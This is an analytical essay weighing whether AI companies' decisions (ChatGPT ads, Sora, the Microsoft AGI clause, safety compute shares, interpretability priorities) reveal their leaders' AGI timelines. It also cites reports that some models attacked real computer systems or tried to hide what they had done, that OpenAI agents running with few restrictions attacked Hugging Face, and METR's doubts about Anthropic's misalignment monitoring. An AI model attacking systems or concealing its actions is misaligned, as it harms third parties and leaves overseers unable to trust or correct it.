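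But OpenAI could not easily change its structure without Microsoft's consent, and it needed the change to raise money. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its promised investment conditional on the restructuring. The reply that a company near AGI needs money to get there first therefore fits this concession better than it fits the ads. The restructuring gave OpenAI access to tens of billions of dollars within months, while the ads will bring in about $1 billion this year.

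### What the early exit was worth

The April revision is easier to quantify. Under the old clause, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft if AGI came before 2030. The value of that right depends on how likely each side thought AGI was by then.

Suppose OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, so it pays Microsoft $10 billion a year from 2027, and the panel can confirm AGI only at the end of a year. The next table compares a 5% chance of confirmation each year with a 30% chance, the same figures used above for an employee's unvested shares. It includes two versions of the old terms because, according to the October announcement, only AGI would end the payments, while press reports on the earlier contract said they would end in 2030 even without AGI.

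| Terms | Expected payments at a 5% yearly chance | Expected payments at a 30% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| New: through 2030, before any cap | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Old, if payments would have ended in 2030 anyway | $37 billion | $25 billion |
| Old, if only AGI would have ended them | $200 billion | $33 billion |

If the payments were due to end in 2030 anyway, the early exit was worth about $15 billion to a company with short timelines and $3 billion to one with long timelines. If only AGI could have ended them, a company with long timelines gained enormously by escaping decades of payments, while one with short timelines lost about $7 billion. Either way, the new terms suit a company with long timelines better. A critic can fairly count OpenAI's agreement as evidence that it did not expect AGI by 2030.

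The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because OpenAI got something in return for giving up the exit. If its payments were due to end in 2030, a $25 billion cap on the remaining payments would have fully compensated even a company with a 30% yearly chance of AGI. OpenAI also gained the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors, which could be worth more than either sum. Even a company that expected AGI soon would probably give up the exit for enough in return, and outsiders don't know how much OpenAI's gains were worth.

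Revenue growth weakens the evidence further. If OpenAI's revenue rose by 20% a year and only AGI could have ended the payments, even a company that saw a 30% chance of AGI each year would have expected to pay about $63 billion under the old terms and $54 billion under the new ones, before any cap. It would have preferred the new terms even though it expected AGI soon.

### A dispute over one word

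A simpler explanation for the change is that nobody could be sure what AGI meant. The definition in OpenAI's charter does not specify which work counts as economically valuable or how to measure it. The $100 billion profit threshold reported for the 2023 contract was easier to measure but had little to do with intelligence. OpenAI might pass it with a very profitable chatbot but not with a highly intelligent system that it gave away. The October announcement replaced the board's judgement with an expert panel's without explaining how the panel should define AGI.

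A lawsuit was a real risk. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later fell out with it, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore not covered by Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case, and few experts would have agreed with him about GPT-4, but the claim would have been harder to dismiss with each new model. With $10 billion a year at stake, OpenAI would have had a strong motive to make the same claim, and Microsoft would have had an equally strong motive to fight it.

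Legal doubt also explains Microsoft's side of the bargain better than beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Microsoft gains under the new terms if AGI comes early, so if the contract were a bet, Microsoft would be the side betting on early AGI. Yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a February 2025 podcast. Someone with that view would not pay much to bet on AGI, but might pay a lot to stop a partner from declaring AGI and ending its payments to Microsoft.

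OpenAI had its own reasons to want certainty. It confirmed about two months after the April revision that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors what it will owe in future years, and payments that end in 2030 are much easier to describe than payments that end when a panel recognizes AGI.

The companies also had more reason to settle doubts about the word "AGI" if they thought someone might soon make a serious claim to have reached it. Two companies that expected nothing resembling AGI for thirty years could have left the clause alone, since neither would have had a plausible case for using it. Five months later, Brockman announced that in his view OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the old clause, his remark could have started a dispute over tens of billions of dollars. This partly offsets the critic's inference from the early exit. Without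 knowing the cap, an observer has little reason to put the likelihood ratio far from 1.

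## Spending on safety

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders who believed this and expected AGI within a few years would seem to have strong reason to spend heavily on making it safe. Their companies' known spending on safety looks small, though the few available figures measure different things.

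### What the figures count

Anthropic has published the clearest figure, an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research driven by AI systems took about 12%. In its first public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) listed solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals.

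The 6% covers a single week and leaves out salaries and the computing that runs Claude for customers. It also depends on what Anthropic calls safety work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and easier to sell. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting any work that improves a model's capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's safety share might be lower under that rule.

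Dean and Larsen give an invented example of how a company might divide its computing. Research with little effect on capabilities gets 4% of the total and capabilities research gets 64%, so the first is about 6% of all research computing. Another 4% runs filters that check for misuse. The company could therefore report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 8%, depending on whether it counts the filters and whether it divides by all its computing or only the part used for research.

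At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic was earning $68 billion a year and spending about $39 billion of that on computing and infrastructure. If half of that spending went to research, which is a rough guess, the 6% share for safety would be about $1.2 billion a year.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published an equivalent share. If OpenAI gave safety 6% of the $32 billion it planned to spend on training models in 2026, that would be $1.9 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", but it did not divide the sum between the two. None of the three companies seems to publish a current count of its safety staff.

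### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised much more. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.)

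The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured "to date", in July 2023. If that was 100 units a year, the team might have been promised 20 units every year or 20 units in total over four years. OpenAI did not make clear which. Its computing supply roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, so either amount would have been a shrinking share of the total.

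| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total computing | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team would have ended up with less than 1% of the company's computing.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their safety team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he went to work for Anthropic. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo,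 who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 people to 16.

OpenAI later closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

This history is better evidence than the size of any one budget, because it compares OpenAI with its own past. In 2023 the company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it wanted a solution to the dangers by mid-2027. Altman now expects early superintelligence by about early 2028, so the original deadline still fits his forecast. If he means what he says, he can't have let the pledge lapse on the grounds that the danger was further off. He may have come to think the problem was easier,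 or that safety researchers worked better when spread across the company. ChatGPT's success had also left OpenAI short of processors, and customers were paying to use some of those it had. All three explanations are compatible with short timelines, but the shortage is a poor excuse for someone who expects superintelligence to be dangerous.

### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades the companies twice a year. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and advocates assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer gave letter grades against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged them.

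| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety, which includes how well a company plans to keep control of highly advanced AI, was the industry's weakest area. The reviewers gave some credit for measures such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and OpenAI's call for institutions to govern AI, but judged such efforts "entirely inadequate". They also objected that much of the companies' research aims to detect when a model is misbehaving, which doesn't prevent the misbehavior.

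In its July 2025 edition, the institute called the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", because companies claimed they would build AGI within the decade but none had scored above a D for existential safety. In December 2025 the institute said no company had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). In the 2026 edition, the institute adds that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match their companies' business practices or lobbying.

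The grades measure how far the companies fall short of what the reviewers think the danger requires, not how hard they are trying. A company could spend half its budget on safety and still get a D if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI.

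In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

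The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

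For anyone who expects AGI soon, METR's reason for agreeing is more worrying than its criticisms, because protection that comes from weak models disappears as the models improve. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed two weeks later and covered the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

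### Insincere or reckless?

Two groups of critics can look at the same budgets and grades and draw opposite conclusions about what company leaders believe.

The sceptics conclude that the leaders don't really expect AGI. Newport's argument about Sora extends easily to safety budgets, though he wasn't discussing them. By the same reasoning, a company that thought it was about to transform the world would surely prepare for the consequences, so one that prepares so little must not think so. In 2025 LeCun said that someone who fears AI as Amodei does and still works on AGI must either be dishonest or think that only he himself can be trusted with it. Someone who thinks the latter could sincerely believe that AGI is near.

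People who expect highly dangerous AI soon tend to conclude that the companies are reckless. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, said in its press release for the Index that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" and kept racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging its risks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the Index's reviewers, said the alarms were sounding now and the danger was not decades away. Another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the grades. He thought the leaders were failing to tell people how urgent the risk was.

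The sceptics assume that a leader who foresaw a disaster would try hard to prevent it, so they infer from modest safety spending that he does not foresee one. Tegmark and Russell accept that he foresees a disaster and conclude that he is not trying hard enough to prevent it. The budget alone can't show who is right. A leader might also expect AGI soon and think that it will probably be safe, in which case modest spending would be neither insincere nor, in his own view, reckless.

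The grades slightly support the second group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders forecast AGI soonest, have the three highest grades for existential safety. If poor preparation were a sign of long timelines, these companies should look no better prepared than the others. Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, has an F, but so does Meta, whose chief executive is pursuing superintelligence. The three leading companies also have more money than most of the others and publish more about their work, which may partly explain their higher grades.

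### When the harm falls on other people

Even a company with ordinary morals may be reckless and spend too little on safety, simply because it would bear only a small part of the harm.

Suppose a $2 billion safety programme would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The gain to society is:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The programme is therefore worth five times what it costs. But a company's owners can lose no more than the company itself, whatever damage it does. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offer price, its own gain is:

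0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion

That is less than the cost, so a company that cared only about its owners' money would turn the programme down.

This refusal is not evidence about timelines. Suppose the disaster can happen only if AGI arrives in the next few years, and the 0.1 points apply only in that case. The company's gain is then multiplied by the probability it assigns to AGI arriving by then. Even if the company is certain that AGI is coming, the gain is $1.5 billion and it still refuses. The next table shows how confident the company and society would each have to be that AGI is coming before paying for programmes with the same effect but different costs.

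| Cost of the programme | Chance of AGI above which society should pay | Chance of AGI above which the company should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 7% |
| $500 million | 5% | 33% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 67% |
| $2 billion | 20% | Never |

Refusing a cheap programme is much more revealing. A company that would not spend even $100 million on this one either puts the chance of AGI below 7% or has some other reason. Critics who want to show that leaders have long timelines should therefore look for cheap, effective precautions that the companies have neglected. For eleven months, Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its filters against biological weapons. Using the filters would probably have been cheap, since the company already had them, but the lapse looks more like an oversight than a decision to save money, and an oversight is weak evidence of anyone's timelines.

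A weakness of the argument is that it uses the company's value today. A leader who expects AGI to make the company ten times as valuable thinks it has $15 trillion to lose, which makes the programme worth $15 billion to the company's owners. He should readily pay for it, and if he doesn't, the sceptics' inference becomes somewhat stronger. The only exception is if he doubts that his company will win the race. If it has a 10% chance of being worth $15 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $1.5 trillion, the same as today.

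If a disaster killed everyone, a chief executive would lose his life as well as his shares. But US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points in one person's risk of death is worth about $10,000. Even a billionaire who valued his own life a thousand times as highly would add only $10 million to the company's side of the calculation. Concern for other people could add far more, and the sceptics and Tegmark disagree about how much of it leaders have.

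### Rivals, researchers and customers

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies, each worth $1.5 trillion, could each run the $2 billion programme, and the disaster would destroy both, whichever one caused it. Each programme is then worth $1.5 billion to each company.

| | The rival pays | The rival does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **The company pays** | Gains $1 billion | Loses $0.5 billion |
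| **The company does not pay** | Gains $1.5 billion | Gains nothing |

Whatever its rival does, the company is half a billion dollars better off not paying, yet both would gain $1 billion if they both paid. This is the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described, and it arises even before counting the ground a company might lose by moving processors from capabilities research to safety. Short timelines make that loss more serious, because a company that falls behind shortly before AGI may have no time to catch up. A leader who expects AGI soon may therefore spend less on safety than he would if he thought AGI was decades away.

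The companies have behaved much as this predicts. The top four companies in the Index have all weakened or dropped promises to stop development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Russell said they were planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. In September 2026 Amodei instead called on the leading developers to slow down together, and Altman and Musk backed him. Days later Anthropic published its computing figures, partly so that other companies could measure theirs in the same way (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated. Outsiders may one day be able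 to check for such a shift, but the differences are small. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error in such figures to about 6%, which is as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

Even a company that wanted to spend much more on safety might struggle to do so, because few researchers know how to work on the alignment of frontier models. When one company hires them from another, as Anthropic did with Leike, the total does not grow. Training new ones takes years, so a company that expects AGI in two has little reason to do it. Anthropic's safety roadmap gives some idea of how limited resources are. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects by four and a half months, because it wanted the same resources for more basic improvements. But the shortage of people explains low spending less well than it used to. Anthropic told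 investors that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so it can now get some more safety work done by buying processors.

Hassabis is more optimistic about commercial pressure. In January 2026 he told Axios that business customers were pushing AI companies towards stronger guarantees about safety, security and the handling of sensitive data. He thought this could be a "training run" for the much greater risks of more autonomous systems.

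Hassabis is probably right that a bank will not buy an AI agent that leaks its clients' records. But customers pay for protection from harm to themselves, and they can judge that protection only by what they have seen a model do. A bank gains little from research into whether a far more capable model would resist being shut down. Customers can also discourage safety measures. Amodei says Anthropic has lost business over some of its own, including its strict biology filters, which also block some legitimate research. To the extent that Hassabis is right, safety spending is also weaker evidence that AGI is near, because a company would spend money to satisfy the bank even if it expected no AGI for fifty years.

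### How little is 6%?

Sceptics usually compare a company's safety spending with what they think a company that expected AGI should spend. They also need to compare it with what a company with long timelines would spend, which may be less than the company actually spends. A company that expected to sell ordinary software for thirty years would want filters and security, but it would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on controlling systems smarter than people.

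An observer could imagine 100 companies that expect AGI to be far off and 100 that expect it soon, then guess how much of its research computing each company would devote to safety.

| Share of research computing for safety | Companies with long timelines | Companies with short timelines | Chance that a company in this row has long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 3% to 10% | 35 | 50 | 41% |
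| Over 10% | 5 | 30 | 14% |

With these guesses, Anthropic's 6% is slight evidence that it has short timelines, although 6% is far less than Tegmark or Russell would want. If customers' demands alone would bring most companies to 5% or 6%, some of the companies with long timelines would move from the first row to the second, which could reverse the result. With the same guesses, a share under 3% would be evidence that OpenAI does not have short timelines, which is one reason it would help if OpenAI published its share.

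*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which Amodei defended the company against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy use of computing to speed up AI research, and its decision to abandon its promise to pause even if other companies did not. Amodei responded with decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including supporting a California safety law, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

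Mowshowitz agreed that these acts had been expensive, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. If Amodei's list is fair, Anthropic cares about more than its owners' money, and the fact that others bear the harm explains less of its behaviour. Its defenders then have to rely more on the explanation Amodei prefers, which is the race with its rivals.

### Research that has to pay off soon

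How a company divides its safety work can be more informative than how much it spends in total. A company that expects AGI in two years should drop safety research that will take ten years, even if that research is better.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. The team investigates why models have misbehaved and builds tools that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity.

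The horizon fits Amodei's forecast well, but Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the models Anthropic already has. These models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers who read that reasoning catch less. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done, and researchers need to find out why. The old programme had also proved difficult. Any of these reasons might have led a team with long timelines to make the same change.

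Google DeepMind probably has long timelines, since Hassabis was still forecasting AGI in five to ten years in January 2026. Yet *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) explained that the company's interpretability researchers had already turned from fully reverse-engineering models to practical problems. If 60% of teams at companies with short timelines would have made such a change by now, and 45% of those at companies with long ones, an observer who began at even odds and learned of the change would put the chance of long timelines at 43%.

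A remark in Anthropic's safety roadmap ties its plans to a date more directly. One of the projects it postponed in May concerned isolated networks, which would cut sensitive systems off from outside. Anthropic wrote that it doubted this was feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". A company that expected powerful AI in the 2040s would have had time to build such networks and no reason to judge them by that deadline. But the remark committed Anthropic to very little, since the company still planned to finish the first phase.

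## What the cases show together

Most of the acts that critics cite are slightly more likely at a company whose leaders expect AGI to be far off, though Anthropic's safety work is slightly more likely at one whose leaders expect it soon. In the table, likelihood ratios above 1 favour long timelines and ratios below 1 favour short ones. All the ratios are guesses, and a reader who weighed the same reasons differently could change most of them by a few tenths.

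| Act | Who decided | Cost to them if AGI is near | Best reply to the usual reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting ads in ChatGPT | OpenAI's leaders | Some processors and some of users' trust | Ads earn money within weeks and appeal to investors | 1.2 |
| Launching Sora | OpenAI's leaders | Processors needed for research | It used a small share of computing and supported research on world models | 1.5 |
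| Closing Sora | OpenAI's leaders | None | Sora was losing users and money anyway | 0.8 |
| Training models on office skills | Research teams and their managers | Little | Better models sell at once | 1.2 |
| Hiring thousands of people | Executives and managers | Little | Most recruits earn back their cost within a year or so | 1.1 |
| Dropping the vesting cliff | OpenAI's leaders | Almost none | Rivals were competing for the same staff | About 1 |
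| Selling vested shares | Hundreds of employees, each for themselves | A large gain, if their company wins | Selling spreads their risk | 1.2 per seller |
| Going public | Anthropic's founders and board | 8% to 11% of future gains | The money insures against enormous computing bills | 1.1 |
| Giving up the AGI clause | OpenAI, in a bargain with Microsoft | Billions of dollars in payments it could have stopped | OpenAI got a cap and new freedoms in return | About 1 |
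| Giving safety 6% of research computing | Anthropic's leaders | A higher risk of disaster | A company with long timelines would probably give less | 0.7 |
| Turning to interpretability work that pays off soon | An Anthropic research team | None | The older programme had proved difficult | 0.75 |

Sora's launch stands out because it used processors, which OpenAI could least spare, and had poor prospects of earning them back.

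### Company decisions and personal ones

The share sales are the only personal decisions in the table. The sellers were handling their own money, but most of them had never made a public forecast. The leaders who had made forecasts were mostly spending other people's money and had to consider boards, investors and rivals. A leader staking his own fortune or career on a date for AGI would be better evidence than either kind of decision, but there are few such cases.

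Career moves come closest. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* lists the claim that Ilya Sutskever would not have left OpenAI to start a much smaller laboratory if superintelligence were near, and the same claim about John Schulman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. All three had seen OpenAI's unreleased models and gave up senior positions. But leaving OpenAI reflects a judgement about the company. Someone who expected AGI in three years and distrusted OpenAI, or thought it had chosen the wrong technical path, had more reason to leave quickly than someone who expected AGI in thirty. The ratio for these departures is therefore close to 1.

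### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

If pieces of evidence are independent, an observer can multiply their likelihood ratios. Five independent acts with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and would raise her probability from 50% to 88%. This is why a long list of mildly odd acts can seem overwhelming.

The acts are not independent if they have the same cause. Suppose that 75 of 100 companies with long timelines urgently need cash, and 50 of 100 companies with short timelines do. Every company that needs cash sells ads, opens a shop, courts business customers, rewrites its contracts and prepares to go public, and the others do none of these things. Each act has a ratio of 75 ÷ 50, or 1.5. But the same companies do all five, so the ratio for all five together is also 1.5. Once the observer has seen the ads, she knows that the company needs cash,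 and the other four acts add no evidence about its timelines.

Real acts overlap less exactly. If each one were also 2% more common among companies that need cash and have long timelines than among those that need cash and have short ones, the five together would give odds of 1.5 × 1.02⁵, or about 1.7 to 1, in favor of long timelines. That is a probability of 62%, still far below 88%. And if the financing reply is right, companies that expect AGI soon need cash most. The 75 and the 50 would then be swapped, and the same five acts would be evidence of short timelines.

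Much of what OpenAI did fits this pattern. It sold ads, restructured, and revised its contract with Microsoft while it was raising money or preparing to sell shares. Axios described even its retreat from consumer products as partly an attempt to impress investors, since closing Sora also removed a source of copyright disputes and deepfake complaints before a share sale.

Each company also needs its own calculation, because an engineer's decision to sell shares in OpenAI has no bearing on what Amodei believes. For OpenAI's leaders, the ratios for ads, Sora's launch and closure, office training and hiring multiply to about 1.9, which would take an observer from even odds to about 65% for long timelines. This calculation treats the acts as independent, so the true figure is probably nearer to 50%. For Anthropic's leaders, the ratios for office training, hiring, the public share sale and the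 two safety items multiply to about 0.76, which would take the same observer from even odds to about 43%.

Critics also choose which acts to list. A company makes thousands of decisions a year, so anyone who writes down only the ones that look odd will have a long list whatever the company's leaders believe. Some entries on the LessWrong list are not about AI companies' decisions, such as the argument that President Trump would not have allowed sales of advanced chips to China if superintelligence were near.

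### Whether anything could count against the claims

Defenders can reply to every case, so their argument can look impossible to refute. Altman said at Sora's launch that it would prepare society for AGI, and when OpenAI closed it, he said the company needed the processors for automated researchers. A critic may wonder which decisions would not fit short timelines if both of these do.

A reply that cites an act in a company's favour implies that the opposite act would have counted against it, because the probabilities of the two must add up to 1. In the estimates given earlier, a company that had launched Sora would go on to close it with probability 0.7 if its leaders had long timelines and 0.85 if they had short ones. It would therefore keep Sora open with probability 0.3 or 0.15. Had OpenAI kept it, the ratio for that decision would have been 2 in favour of long timelines, and launch and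 survival together would have given a ratio of 3, or 75% for long timelines. Keeping the app would thus have counted against Altman by more than closing it counts in his favour.

The objection does succeed against a defender who waits to see what a company does and then finds a reason for it. Writing down expectations beforehand would prevent this. For example, Amodei will soon have to report any trades in Anthropic's shares, and Google may yet put ads in Gemini. Critics and defenders could say now how likely they think such trades and ads are if AGI is near and if it is far off.

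Critics can be just as flexible. In October 2025 Newport took Sora and the plans for erotica as a sign that OpenAI no longer believed its technology was about to remake the economy. Eleven months later, his *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) described people at OpenAI and Anthropic as true believers. Several Anthropic employees had just said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. As an example of the harm such beliefs can do, Newport cited an attack that summer on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had been running with few restrictions. He thought OpenAI had been reckless because it saw a hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He allowed that a coming share sale might have added to the pressure, but his sources had increasingly convinced him that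 "commitment to futurist ideas" drove much of the irresponsible behaviour.

He may have been right both times, since companies change and he had learned more. But he still believed that neither company could build superintelligence. He had changed his mind about the leaders' sincerity but not about the technology, so his view of the technology cannot have depended much on their conduct.

### Conduct that would be harder to explain

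Some acts would have a ratio much further from 1 than anything in the first table.

| What the company uses | Hard to explain under short timelines | Hard to explain under long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Delaying a major training run to serve more free users | Closing a popular, profitable product to free processors for research |
| Researchers | Moving the best ones from training models to choosing ads | Moving successful product teams to research with nothing to sell |
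| Money | Paying regular dividends while short of computing power | Buying far more computing than ordinary customers could pay for |
| Staff | Guaranteeing salaries until 2035 | Ending the recruitment of junior researchers because AI will soon do their work |
| Products | Building a business that breaks even in the late 2030s | Keeping the best model from customers for years to use it in research |

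The second column has partial examples. Google sells and rents its AI chips to Anthropic, a close rival, although all the leading companies are short of processors. That would be strange if Google's leaders thought a race to AGI would be over in two years. It makes more sense given that Google owns part of Anthropic and that Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was still forecasting AGI in five to ten years in January 2026. OpenAI is developing a consumer device with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. According to court filings that Axios reported in March 2026, the device will not go on sale before February 2027, about a year before Altman's date for early superintelligence. A year is a short time for a new kind of device to earn back its cost, though OpenAI may want to own the device through which people use AGI.

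The closure of Sora is the best-known example of conduct that seems to require a belief in short timelines, but it does not meet the standard in the table because Sora was neither profitable nor still growing. According to a report cited by Axios, OpenAI told staff on the day it announced the closure that other executives would take over Altman's oversight of safety and security so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centers. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* noted that Fidji Simo, who had run the applications business, became head of "AGI Deployment". The new title required no sacrifice from OpenAI, and Simo had just told employees to drop "side quests" in favour of coding and business users. OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic, so it might have done the same even if it expected no AGI for decades.

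In Stratechery's September interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman again blamed the closure on a shortage of computing power. The interviewer asked whether having a consumer hit had distracted the company. Brockman saw "some truth" in the complaint that OpenAI had been late to AI agents, but he called its billion users an investment that would pay off as models improved.

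OpenAI has set more specific, dated targets for automating its own research. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. By "intern" it meant AI that can do clearly specified pieces of research when people direct it, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

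A dated target is riskier than a vague forecast because everyone can see when the date has passed. But OpenAI defined the target and judged for itself whether it had met the target. It also acknowledged that people still chose what to research, and that they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's spending on this work is better evidence than the target. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but it could have used those processors to serve customers. A company that thought AGI was far off might still spend as much if agents made its researchers productive enough.

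The computing contracts are harder to reconcile with long timelines. In November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centers while bringing in about $13 billion a year (Fortune, 2025), so the commitments equalled more than a century of revenue at that rate. Three months later OpenAI gave investors a figure of $600 billion by 2030, which suggests that much of the larger sum was far off or not firm. Companies can also overbuild without expecting AGI, as telecoms firms did when they laid far too much cable in the late 1990s. Suppose 40% of companies with short timelines would have made commitments on this scale, and 20% of those with long ones. The ratio of long to short is then 0.5, which cancels the combined 1.9 for OpenAI's other acts and returns the observer to almost even odds.

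Whether an AI company sells products seems to depend more on what its investors will tolerate and how its founder likes to work than on when the founder expects AGI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. But when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2025, he thought AI that could learn as well as a person might take five to twenty years. His timeline was less certain than Altman's and probably longer, yet Altman's company was selling ads within three months of the interview.

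### The test of 2026

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport counted himself among the critics who, by late 2025, argued that AI was stalling well short of superintelligence, and wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. Technical evidence unrelated to video apps also supported longer timelines. Developers had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but this had not made the models able to book a flight or organize an event. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reported that this shortfall had persuaded a senior employee of an AI company to expect AGI later.

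The evidence soon changed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that opinion had already begun to swing back by the time the organization published its video about the longer timelines. Models were completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that models also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.

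The results in mathematics were the most dramatic. In September OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Mukunda (2026) pointed out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that only three years earlier the company had been announcing that its models were good at grade-school mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

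AI research also sped up. Williams cites a METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Also in October 2025, Newport pointed to Sora as evidence that the technology had fallen short.

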